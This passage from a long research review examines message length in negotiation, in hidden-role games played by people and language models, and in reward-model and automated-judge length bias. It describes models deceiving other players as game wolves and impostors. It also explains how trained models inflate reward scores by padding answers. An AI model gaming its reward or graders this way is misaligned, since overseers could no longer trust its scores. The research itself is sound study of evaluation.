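A firm bargainer makes few concessions. Firm bargainers are often brief, because someone who won't concede may have little to explain, and "That is final" sounds firmer than a paragraph of apologies. But an agent can be firm without being brief, and vice versa.

One participant in the competition created an agent called "Loser" and instructed it to be the worst negotiator possible. The agent was extremely firm and incompetent. As the seller of the chair, it asked for $200 and refused to lower its price, even after the buyer mentioned similar chairs at $120. Its last message was fairly wordy, at 45 words, and repeated that it could sell the chair to the store for only $40. The buyer walked away.

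"Mr. Nice Guy", which scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance, was wordy but not firm. It asked $100 for the same chair. The buyer replied that the store charged $120 and asked for a price closer to that. Mr. Nice Guy lowered its price anyway, to $90 and then $85, and finally accepted $80. Its messages would have been much shorter without the thanks and compliments, but Mr. Nice Guy would still have missed an offer above its asking price.

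Inject+Voss combined short wording with firmness. It was instructed to answer every offer with "how am I supposed to do that?", a seven-word question that concedes nothing. It was to accept only after hearing the same offer five times in a row, unless it had already tricked its opponent into revealing the opponent's best offer. This could produce a long conversation of very short messages. The drawback of these tactics was that opponents rated their experience with it worse than their experience with almost nine in ten other agents.

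Studies of human negotiators partly support tough wording. Jeong, Minson and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive*, compared a "warm and friendly" style with a "tough and firm" one in negotiations over price. They kept the first offer the same, so the tough negotiators couldn't win by asking for more. In both a field experiment and a laboratory experiment, the tough style led to better prices because people responded to it with more favourable counter-offers. In the laboratory, people who faced tough negotiators were no less satisfied and enjoyed the interaction no less than those who faced warm ones. Other participants had predicted that warm messages would get better prices.

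This result matters for brevity because the tough messages were also shorter. The researchers compared the two styles with a computer program and found that they differed mainly in length and politeness. The tough messages might have worked because they had fewer words, because they lacked polite phrases that suggested a willingness to pay more, or both. To find out, the researchers would have needed long tough messages and short warm ones, such as "Thanks so much! Could you do 4,000?"

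The experiments with people seem to conflict with the MIT competition, where warm agents earned more, partly because they measured different things. The competition's dominance rating covered strategy as well as tone, including how to set a first offer and when to threaten to leave. A dominant agent could therefore cause an impasse through its demands, however it worded them. Negotiations that ended in a deal are a closer comparison, and in those, warm agents did get worse prices for the table. The van buyer might do best to make a reasonable offer in plain wording, rather than an extreme offer in either style.

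Firm offers can also work when a refusal doesn't end the talks. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and specially built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents gained the most, using aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. A rejection does less harm if the bargainer can make another proposal than if the other side leaves for good. The result supports firmness in that setting, but it doesn't show whether a firm proposal should be long or short.

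### Stronger agents and weaker ones

Brevity could still accompany bargaining skill without contributing to it, and testing that requires agents of different ability.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games in which agents divided items, negotiated treaties or agreed on a shared budget. More capable models increased the total gain but also took more of it from weaker opponents. The researchers varied the models' capability, the number of agents and how much the agents' interests conflicted, but not message length, so the results can't show whether brevity helped. Counting the words in those games could still show whether the agents that took more from their opponents also wrote less.

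The stakes can be modest in ordinary purchases. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that in retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have if both agents had been equally capable. That would be about 80 pounds on the van. The article also describes a purchase that avoided an impasse but was not a success. The user hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, and the agent negotiated the price down from $1,000 and bought it for $900.

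Researchers disagree about how much general ability helps. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compares human negotiators with four language models, reports that better models did not bargain better. The models stuck to extreme positions whatever their bargaining power, whereas people adapted. Four models are too few to establish a trend, so the larger study is stronger evidence. Still, a test of whether brevity goes with bargaining skill should measure that skill by results, not by how advanced the model is.

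### Talk and success in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, fight for 34 supply centres. They exchange private messages to arrange alliances, which they are free to betray, and then all move at once. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied about 4,000 games between people, using a language model to label the messages for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport and apologising.

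Players who used any of these tactics more tended to gain more supply centres that year. Discussing moves had the strongest link, with a correlation of 0.24, or about 6% of the variation in gains. Eventual winners also used more tactics than losers who held the same number of centres.

This study did measure length, but length was hard to separate from the tactics. The number of sentences and the number of tokens a player wrote each had a correlation of at least 0.83 with the use of every tactic. Length therefore accounted for at least 69% of the variation in the use of each tactic. Li and colleagues adjusted for length when they examined yearly gains, but such strong correlations leave little variation in tactic use that is independent of length. Their comparison of winners with losers adjusted for the number of years played, which doesn't account for differences in how much players wrote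 per year.

The researchers also trained models to predict from the messages whether a player would gain centres. The models were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The content of the messages was more informative than their length. In the most accurate model, discussing moves contributed 18.7% of the predictive power and rapport 11.6%, while length contributed 3.7% directly.

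None of this evidence suggests that terse players do better. It also doesn't show that writing more wins games, because other players have good reason to contact someone who is doing well, and that person then has more messages to answer. Likewise, a player with no allies left may write little because other players no longer listen to them.

SPIN-Bench, a 2025 set of tests that also includes Diplomacy, studied language models instead of people. It reported that having to negotiate made the reasoning of o1, an otherwise strong planner, less coherent. This comparison was between play with and without social interaction, and did not test the effect of message length.

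### One sentence compared with none

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested very short messages in much simpler games. In each of ten rounds, two agents chose A or B, and their payoffs depended on both choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the agents did better if both chose A than if both chose B, but each could gain by choosing B while the other chose A. In half of the 19,200 pairs, the agents exchanged non-binding one-sentence messages ("cheap talk") before choosing.

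On average, agents switched between A and B after 63.8% of rounds without messages and after 18.9% with one-sentence messages. Pairs with messages also chose A together more often, and average payoffs rose in all four games.

Much of the effect's size comes from how strangely two of the four models played without messages. More than 90% of the Qwen agents switched after every round, even in games where staying with A would have been the better choice. The other two models, Gemma and Falcon, started with much lower switching rates and changed far less.

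Lorè and colleagues also tested whether the meaning of the partner's message mattered by replacing it with unrelated text. For Qwen, the real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points and the unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon, the two had about the same effect. But when they presented the unrelated text as a message from the partner, expected switching rose in all four models. The agents responded to the text's presence and source as well as its meaning.

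The experiment shows that one sentence can be better than none, but every message was one sentence long, so it doesn't show whether one is better than three. It also measured how steadily the agents played and how much they earned, not whether one gained an advantage over the other, so two agents that help each other choose A aren't necessarily skilled at bargaining over a van.

### A test of length alone

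No published bargaining experiment appears to have varied message length while keeping offers, reasons and tone the same. Jeong and colleagues came close, but their tough messages were less polite as well as shorter. *LLM Rationalis?* includes negotiations in ordinary language and others with only numerical offers. Comparing them tests the effect of language rather than length, because removing all the words also removes the reasons, questions and tone.

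AI agents make a better test possible. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes giving agents exact levels of warmth and dominance, and switching them from one to the other at a set point, which people can't do reliably. For example, an agent might begin warmly to build trust and become more dominant when it is time to settle. Researchers could control message length similarly. They could take the agents from the MIT competition and have another model shorten or lengthen each message before the opponent saw it, while keeping its content and any thanks.

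Researchers could use existing transcripts to answer the easier question of whether skilled bargainers happen to write less. Vaccaro and colleagues have promised to release theirs, and *PieArena* (2026) adds more than 25,000 negotiations between language-model agents and 167 between people at a business school. Researchers would need to compare agents in the same role and the same negotiation, since rental talks had almost twice as many messages as talks about a chair. They would also need to include impasses, because an agent that makes one excellent deal and drives away nine opponents would look very skilled in a sample that contains only deals.

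## Hidden-role games: talkative players, quiet players and lies

In a hidden-role game, unlike in a negotiation, players have to work out who is on which side from what the others say and do. The best-known example is Mafia, also called Werewolf. Dmitry Davidoff designed it in the 1980s to pit an informed minority against an uninformed majority (de Ruiter and Kachergis, *The Mafiascum Dataset*, 2018).

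A few players secretly become the mafia, and the rest are bystanders. Only the mafia know everyone's side. Each night they privately choose a bystander to eliminate. Each day all the survivors talk, then vote one player out. The bystanders win by voting out every mafia member, and the mafia win once they are no longer outnumbered (or, in some versions, once they are the majority). During the day, the mafia therefore have to join the discussion about who the mafia are and steer suspicion towards a bystander.

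Players who stay silent can look suspicious because an innocent player has good reason to help find the hidden opponents. Players who talk constantly can also look suspicious, because they may be trying to control the vote.

### What each role gains by talking

Suppose six people play Werewolf, and two of them are wolves. One of the four villagers is the Seer, who learns one player's role each night. An ordinary villager knows only that two of the other five players are wolves, so each of the five has a 40% chance of being one. If the Seer finds a wolf and says so, and the others believe her, they can vote that wolf out the same day. If she says nothing and the wolves kill her that night, the other villagers never learn what she found.

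A wolf has to invent things, and every invention gives the others something to check. Suppose each false claim has a 10% chance of exposing the wolf:

chance of exposure after *n* claims = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

The wolf's risk comes to 27% after three claims and 65% after ten. An honest player who makes a suspicious-looking mistake in 1% of claims has a risk of only about 10% after ten. A wolf should therefore make fewer claims than an honest player with something to report, unless the extra claims win over enough voters to justify the risk.

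Even a true statement can expose a wolf. Foaster, which runs a benchmark where language models play Werewolf, describes a game in which nobody died on the first night. The wolves had attacked a player called Alice, but the Witch, a villager with one healing potion, had saved her. In its analysis the next day, a wolf played by Kimi-K2 asked why the wolves had chosen someone as quiet as Alice. Only the wolves and the Witch could have known that Alice was the target. The wolf then claimed to be the Witch, which kept it alive for a while, until the real Witch poisoned it. In another game, a wolf played by Gemini 2.5 Pro announced whom the Witch had saved, and the villagers voted it out.

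Honest players can also suffer for what they say. In one of Foaster's games, the Seer correctly named a wolf on the first day. The wolf, who was the village's elected mayor, called this a rushed accusation that would divide the group, and the village voted out the Seer. In another game, the Seer tried to stay safe by committing to nothing. Two wolves played by GPT-5 attacked him for being evasive, and the village voted him out.

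### Silent players are usually innocent

In Milgrom's disclosure model, silence is bad news because a seller with good evidence would show it. An innocent Mafia player usually has no such evidence, so silence needn't mean guilt. In *Putting the Con in Context* (2022), Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero analysed 44 online games and found that 96% of the players who never wrote anything were bystanders:

| Role | Players | Never wrote anything | Share |
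|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 87 | 3 | 3.4% |
| Bystander | 334 | 69 | 20.7% |

The last column is more useful than the 96% because most players are bystanders. Bystanders were six times as likely as mafia to be silent. With no other information, an observer would put the chance that a player was mafia at 21%, and learning that the player was silent would lower it to 4%.

Part of this gap probably comes from the rules. The games seem to have started at night, so the first victim, normally a bystander, would have been eliminated before the first public discussion. This could account for as many as 44 of the 69 silent bystanders. Without those 44, bystanders would be only 2.5 times as likely as mafia to be silent. The mafia also had a private chat at night, and a mafia member who wrote only there may not count as silent. Silence is still a poor reason to suspect someone in these games, but it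 is weaker evidence of innocence than the 96% suggests.

Active players were harder to judge. Ibraheem and colleagues labelled the messages in five games by hand and found that mafia members mentioned other players, and proposed eliminating them, about twice as often as bystanders did. In one test game, a language model they had trained to estimate who was mafia gave its highest estimate, 98%, to a bystander who kept mentioning and accusing people. Human players could easily make the same mistake about an innocent person who is trying hard to find the mafia.

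### Number of messages and words per message

In most experiments with language models, the players take turns, so nobody has to decide when to speak. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, let everyone write at any time. They ran 21 games of Mafia with 64 people, who each played a little over two games on average. Each game had 7 to 12 players, including one language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The people knew a model was playing but not which character it was.

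The model first decided whether to speak or wait. It was instructed to be more talkative if it had sent less than its share of the messages (one in eight, with eight active players) and to listen if it had sent more. When it chose to speak, it received a second set of instructions, to write one short, casual sentence. The message then appeared after a delay of one second per word, to imitate typing.

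| Average | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per daytime discussion | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Words per message | 4.2 | 10.7 |
| Words per discussion (roughly, from the two rows above) | 19 | 46 |

The model sent about as many messages as a person, but its messages were two and a half times as long, so whether it counts as talkative depends on whether one counts messages or words. It won about as often as people did, both as mafia and as a bystander.

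The longer messages therefore don't seem to have hurt the model's results much, but 21 games are too few to rule out a fairly large effect. If the model's true chance of winning were 50%, it could easily win anywhere from about 30% to 70% of 21 games. Winning also depends on the whole team, so one player's style has limited influence.

People often recognised the model. After each game they guessed which player it was, and 59.6% were right, compared with about 15% expected from random guessing. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless take this as a sign that people struggled. The length of the model's messages may have helped people recognise it. But recognising it would not in itself have made it look guilty, because every game included a model, whichever side it was on.

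### Why groups vote out talkative players

Eckhaus and colleagues also ranked the players in each daytime discussion by how many messages they had sent. The group most often voted out the player who had sent the most. This seems to support sending fewer messages.

But players may send more messages because others already suspect them. Suppose everyone in a game has sent four messages when three players accuse Dana. She answers each of them, which brings her total to seven, and the group votes her out anyway. She is now the most talkative player, although talking isn't what made the others suspicious. Ranking players by their total messages can't distinguish Dana from someone who was accused because they talked so much.

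A fairer test would count only the messages that each player sent before anyone accused them. Eckhaus and colleagues have released their data with the time of every message, so other researchers could run this test. The rules of a game can also keep an accused player from sending a burst of replies. In Foaster's version of Werewolf, each player can speak at most once in each of three rounds a day.

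The model's results don't settle the question either, because its instructions kept it close to the average number of messages. An experimenter would have to make it unusually talkative in some games and unusually quiet in others, then compare how often people voted it out.

### More words, but no more wins

A larger experiment found almost no connection between the amount of talk and winning. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, with Llama 3.2 playing every role. Crewmates do tasks around a map while one or more impostors secretly kill them. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk and then vote on whether to eject somebody. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting every impostor.

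The researchers estimated how several features of a game related to the crew's chance of winning. The number of words per message, words per discussion and discussions per game made almost no difference. Crews did much better when they ejected more players, and much worse when there were more impostors.

Wordy groups of this model did no better than quiet ones, but these figures cover whole games, so an individual impostor might still gain by writing less than everyone else. The model may also have had little useful to say. About 98% of its messages were directives, such as suggestions to check a certain room. A group could exchange hundreds of words like this without learning who had been near the body.

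The impostors' deception was mostly vague. Milkowski and Weninger used another model, Gemini, to sort deceptive messages into three kinds:

| Kind of deception | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation (being vague) | "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." | 91.2% |
| Falsification (stating something false) | "I was in Medbay the whole time" | 2.2% |
| Concealment (leaving something out) | "I finished my tasks quickly" | 0.7% |

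Gemini couldn't classify the remaining 6%. The vague answer is the longest of the three examples, at 12 words, yet it gives the other players the least to check. An impostor can therefore avoid contradictions by making few definite claims, even in a long answer. A liar's risk of exposure probably depends more on the number of claims than on the number of words.

Vagueness didn't reliably predict who won, though, and neither did the other two kinds of deception. Vagueness was more common in games with more ejections, perhaps because impostors became evasive as the others grew suspicious.

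### Do liars write less or more?

If liars tended to write less, a short message would be a reason to suspect deception, whether or not the deception was skilful. Liars might write less because it leaves them fewer statements to keep consistent and fewer details to invent. But they may need more words to make a false story convincing.

Most research has found that liars write less. De Ruiter and Kachergis describe a 2015 review by Valerie Hauch and colleagues, which combined 44 studies and found that liars used fewer words than people telling the truth. Some exceptions are large. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *What Words Do We Use to Lie?*, cite an experiment on computer-based conversation in which liars wrote 28% more.

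*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019) describes two experiments in which Judee Burgoon and colleagues asked some people to deceive a partner and others to be truthful. In the first, held by email, liars wrote longer messages than truthful people did. In the second, held face to face or by text chat, liars' messages were shorter, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

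Studies of Mafia have also produced conflicting results. In 2008 Lina Zhou and Yu-wei Sung examined 1,192 games from a Chinese website, where players had three minutes to discuss each vote in a chat room, and found that the liars wrote fewer words. De Ruiter and Kachergis studied 685 games on Mafiascum, an English-language forum where one day of the game usually lasts two weeks. Mafia members there wrote longer posts than townsfolk but posted less often, so the total number of words did not differ reliably between the two groups.

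The forum is a particularly useful source because it assigns roles at random. Wordy people can't choose to be mafia, so any reliable difference should come from the role itself. The differences were small. A randomly chosen mafia member would have longer posts than a randomly chosen member of the townsfolk about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if role made no difference.

De Ruiter and Kachergis suggest that townsfolk post whatever comes into their heads because they know their thoughts are genuine, while the mafia wait, then add detail to make their story convincing. This would explain why the mafia write longer posts but post less often. The mafia might also enjoy the game less, or hold back because they expect anything they write to attract attention.

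Everyday lies give yet another picture. Dou and colleagues used seven days of text messages from an app that asked people, each time they sent a message, whether it was deceptive. Lies averaged 8.2 words and truthful messages 7.4. Nearly all of this gap came from students:

| Sender | Words per lie | Words per truthful message |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Non-students | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Women | 9.2 | 8.0 |
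| Men | 7.2 | 7.0 |

Dou and colleagues suspect that students were lying about different things. An excuse for missing a party takes more explaining than "I'm falling asleep!", one of the lies in the collection. The averages are also not quite consistent, since truthful messages were longer in both the student and non-student groups than overall, though the groups may leave some people out.

Several differences between these settings could explain the conflict:

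| Setting | Time available | What the liar had to do | Liars' writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email experiment (2004) | Several days | Argue for a plan the liar knew was wrong | More words |
| Chinese chat-room Mafia (2008) | 3 minutes per discussion | Avoid a vote | Fewer words |
| Mafiascum forum (2018) | About two weeks per discussion | Avoid a vote | Longer but fewer posts |
| Text messages (2017) | Usually unlimited | Often just give an excuse | Slightly longer messages |

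Time is one likely reason. A liar with two weeks can prepare a detailed post and check it against earlier ones, while a liar in a three-minute chat has to invent the details immediately. The task matters too. In Zhou and colleagues' email experiment, students had to talk a partner into a bad plan for surviving an imaginary emergency, which they could hardly do without giving arguments.

The honest people with whom the liars were compared also differed between the two studies. In the email experiment, they were students who had to take part and didn't know that anyone might be lying to them. In the Chinese games, they had chosen to play and were trying to find the liar. De Ruiter and Kachergis point out that this could make honest players write more. The liars in the two studies might therefore have put in similar effort but seemed wordy compared with bored students and quiet compared with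 keen players.

Gröndahl and Asokan reviewed the wider research on written deception and concluded that no feature of writing style consistently indicates lying across different subjects. They recommend comparing the content of texts instead. In a game of Mafia, that would mean checking a player's account of yesterday's vote against the record rather than counting the words in it.

### Length before a betrayal

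Players in Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, hide when they plan to betray an ally, though they have no hidden roles. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) looked for warning signs in 249 online games containing 145,000 messages.

The researchers could identify friends and enemies from the moves on the board. Two players were friends if their armies repeatedly supported each other, and a betrayal occurred when one of them began attacking the other. The researchers paired each betrayal with a friendship that lasted, matched for length and for when it occurred in the game. They used only messages from before the last friendly move, when the victim still trusted the betrayer. In one game, Austria called Germany's plan perfect and thanked Germany warmly before invading its territory.

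The two players sent less equal numbers of messages in friendships that ended in betrayal than in lasting ones. Future betrayers tended to write more but shorter sentences per message than players in lasting friendships. They were also more positive and wrote less about future plans.

The pattern changed just before the attack. Niculae and colleagues compared the last season before the final friendly move with earlier seasons of the same friendships, and found that betrayal was more likely to be imminent when the betrayer wrote fewer sentences. An ally's long messages were therefore a slight warning of eventual betrayal, and a switch to shorter ones was a slight warning that it would come soon. Someone who saw only one short message and didn't know how the player usually wrote couldn't use either sign.

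These signs were weak even in combination. A model that used all of them, including politeness and positive language, could tell friendships that would end in betrayal from lasting ones 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. Niculae and colleagues note that the model did better than the victims, who hadn't seen the betrayal coming. But the data include only friendships in which the victim kept cooperating until the end, so players who noticed the signs and attacked first wouldn't be counted as victims.

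Shorter messages just before a betrayal don't show that brevity helps the betrayer. The betrayer may have stopped making joint plans that they didn't intend to carry out.

### Low-profile and domineering wolves

Foaster's benchmark can be used to compare playing styles. In each game, one model controlled two wolves and another controlled four villagers. Each pair of models played ten games, with each model taking both sides. Foaster then gave every model separate Elo ratings as wolves and as villagers. Elo is a rating system from chess in which a player gains points by winning, and more points for beating a strong opponent.

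| Model | Foaster's description of its style as a wolf | Wolf rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Calm and controlling | 1508 |
| Grok-4-fast | Patient and low-profile | 1242 |
| Kimi-K2 | Bold and domineering | 1168 |
| GPT-5-mini | Assertive and combative | 1107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cautious and imitative | 1103 |

Grok-4-fast often declined to run for mayor and said just enough to avoid seeming silent. It let the villagers argue, then encouraged whichever mistake they were already making. Kimi-K2 tried to take charge from the start and made daring false claims. On the usual Elo scale, the gap of 74 points between them would multiply the odds of beating the same opponent by about 1.5:

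ratio of odds = 10^(difference in ratings / 400)

This is a modest lead, and with about five games as wolves against each opponent, it could be luck. The cautious Gemini 2.5 Flash and the combative GPT-5-mini were almost exactly level. GPT-5 was far ahead of all of them, and it played conspicuously. It ran for mayor, set rules for the discussion and demanded evidence from everyone else.

Opposite styles can therefore produce similar results, and the best wolf was one of the most dominant. But the descriptions are Foaster's interpretations of the games, not measurements, and its one-sentence summaries of GPT-5-mini and Grok-4 are identical. The descriptions also cover how assertive a model is, which isn't the same as how much it writes, since a domineering wolf can order a vote in five words.

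The models also differ in general ability, so GPT-5 might have won just as often with a quieter style. A better test is to rewrite the same model's messages in a different style, as one Werewolf experiment did.

### How agents read one another's length

The Elimination Game, developed by lechmazur, starts with eight language models and gives them all the same word limits (*Elimination Game Benchmark*). In each round, every player makes a public statement of up to 80 words, then has three private exchanges with chosen partners, with limits of 70, 50 and 30 words per message. The players then vote secretly to eliminate one of them. When two are left, the eliminated players choose the winner.

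Nobody starts with a hidden role, but the players form and break secret alliances, so they have similar reasons to study one another's messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet commented that another player's message was "notably longer and more elaborate" and might come from someone trying too hard to please everyone. The message can't have been very long, given the limits, so the agent seems to have judged it against the others' messages, much as people in a Mafia game notice who talks more than the rest.

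In other remarks, models treated quietness as a weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described two players as genuine but possibly too passive, and DeepSeek R1 suggested targeting quieter players because others saw them as less adaptable. An agent that wrote less to avoid suspicion could therefore become a target because it seemed weak.

In lens-model terms, these remarks show agents using length as a cue, but they don't show that the cue is valid, because they don't establish whether the player with the longer message really was trying to please everyone. Lechmazur also picked the remarks for entertainment, so they can't show how often agents pay attention to length or whether it changes their votes.

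The benchmark ranks models by average words per message and, separately, by a skill rating based on how long they survive. In a ranking of 24 models from early 2025, GPT-4.5 Preview came first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet third and DeepSeek R1 fifth.

Comparing those two rankings would quickly test whether terse models survive longer, but the word limits would make the result harder to interpret. DeepSeek R1 sent some clipped messages, such as "Locked in. P3 today. Final two awaits." An agent might write like that by choice, or because it has only 30 words for its last private message before the vote. A fairer comparison would use public statements from the first round, when all eight players are still in the game and have the same 80-word limit.

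## How reward models and automated judges score length

An agent's opponents react to the length of its messages. The reward model that helps train the agent and the automated judge that grades it can also have a length bias.

### How a slight preference grows

Length bias often starts with human preferences. Suppose people compare pairs of equally good answers and choose the one that is 100 words longer 60% of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough. A reward model trained on these comparisons only has to predict which answer people chose, and length is much easier to detect than accuracy.

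Suppose each score, *r*, in the Bradley-Terry formula has a part for quality, *q*, and a part for length, *L*:

*r* = *q* + *bL*

chance that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + e^−[(*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ) + *b*(*L*ᵢ − *L*ⱼ)])

If the answers are equally good, their scores differ only in the length part. A 60% chance of winning requires a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, so *b* is about 0.004 points per word. A real reward model's scores can behave this way even though the model doesn't calculate them in two parts.

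The bias becomes more serious when developers train another model to earn high scores, because adding words is easier than improving quality. Adding 500 words also raises the score by about 2 points, which gives an answer an 88% chance of beating an equally good one, even if nobody ever compared answers that differed so much in length.

In an early study, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences. In each set, the preferred answer was slightly more often the longer one. The resulting reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Training models to raise these scores lengthened the average answer to general questions from 100 tokens to 230, with smaller increases for technical answers and dialogues.

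To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. For general questions, only 2% of the gain in reward came from better scores at the same length. The share was 27% for dialogues and 53% for technical answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers by how close they were to a target length. On general questions, automated judges preferred the resulting model to the untrained one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained in the normal way. The judges' length bias, if they had one, can't fully explain this result, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the untrained model produced even longer text but won only 48% of the time.

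Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones didn't reliably fix the problem either. On general questions, it removed the reward model's preference for length, but the model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On dialogues, most of the correlation with length remained.

### Judges that like padding and judges that don't

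Developers have since tried to remove length bias from their training data, and scorers no longer all favor longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five automated judges on 50 pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer to each question and then an expanded version meant to add detail but no new facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Since the expanded answers were mostly filler, an unbiased judge should have rated each pair a tie.

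Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. For example, a judge that chose the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, chose the shorter one in 8 and called 12 ties would score (30 − 8)/50, or +0.44.

| Judge | Simple instructions | Told to reason step by step | Reasoning plus a list of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
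| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With simple instructions, three judges clearly preferred the longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter ones. Claude chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, which could be chance. Its preference also reversed when the instructions changed, as GPT-4o's did. The criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning, which might favour long answers, but asking for step-by-step reasoning was enough to reverse the preference. Describing Claude as a judge that likes brevity would therefore be misleading without stating its instructions.

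In 16 of the pairs, the attempted expansion came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the results measure a preference for the longer text, which was the padded version in most pairs but not all.

The judges could still detect missing content. In 25 other pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length. When given simple instructions, each judge chose the full answer at least 88% of the time.

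A much larger study seems to show that length bias has almost disappeared. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that human experts had compared in pairs. The correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

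All five of Soumik's models were among the 21, and none had a correlation above 0.004. Llama 3.3 70B, which strongly preferred the longer answers in Soumik's test, had a correlation of only 0.001. The difference probably comes from the tests. MT-Bench answers differ in quality as well as length, which gives a judge better reasons to choose between them. A correlation near zero could also hide a bias if the longer answers tended to be slightly worse. Norman and colleagues limit their finding to the one set of judging instructions they used.

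Length still mattered in a November 2026 test with very similar texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarised 200 *Guardian* science articles and four judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which the judge reached a decision, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers.

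The researchers then limited each summary to about a tenth of its article's length. They used a program to count the words and had the model revise up to 100 times, showing it each time how far it was from the target. The longer summary now won about 57% of decided pairs, and the average length gap between winners and losers shrank to about one word. This doesn't prove that length alone caused the original 74%, since a longer summary may have included something useful that the revision removed. The researchers also didn't ask people which summaries they preferred.

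With length controlled, the order of the summaries became the main problem. When judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order changed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the instructions. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't see much difference in quality. Judges may use length in a similar way, which would distort close comparisons most, such as those between two competent negotiators who make the same offer.

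*Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that judge speech also show a significant bias related to verbosity.

### Reward models that mark down long answers

Some newer reward models appear to have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school maths problems, where a correct solution can be long or short. A small Llama model tried each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They asked the same model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times its length.

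The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the verbose correct ones 477. The correct and incorrect solutions were therefore about the same length in the first comparison, while in the second the correct ones were more than twice as long. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution higher. The last column comes from a correction described below.

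| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose correct solution, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa had the highest score in its column, 83.7%, apparently because it chose the longer solution, which in this test was always the correct one. When the solutions were about equally long, it did no better than guessing. If the researchers had lengthened the incorrect solutions instead, DeBERTa would probably have done very badly.

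The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for long answers. The rewriting may also have contributed. A small model that expands a correct solution can add a mistake or a confusing explanation, which a reward model should score lower. A set of verbose incorrect solutions would have helped show whether the models penalized length itself.

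A reward model can mark down length in maths and still give longer answers higher scores overall. On RewardBench 2, a broader collection of questions and answers, Skywork-Llama-8B tended to score longer answers higher (correlation 0.27), though those answers may simply have been better.

### Taking length out of the score

Developers can correct for length by adjusting the judge's results, by changing the reward model, or by penalizing the trained model for every word it writes. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known example of the first approach. AlpacaEval uses an automated judge to choose between a model's answers to 805 instructions and those of a baseline model. The correction estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

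It does this by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts, with three terms:

log-odds of winning = model + length + instruction

length = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

The model term represents how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some tasks being harder than others. φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out at −1 and 1, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, extra words make little difference.

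Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4, φ is 1, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. On an instruction of average difficulty, with an instruction term of zero, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76:

log-odds = −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, or a 59% chance of winning
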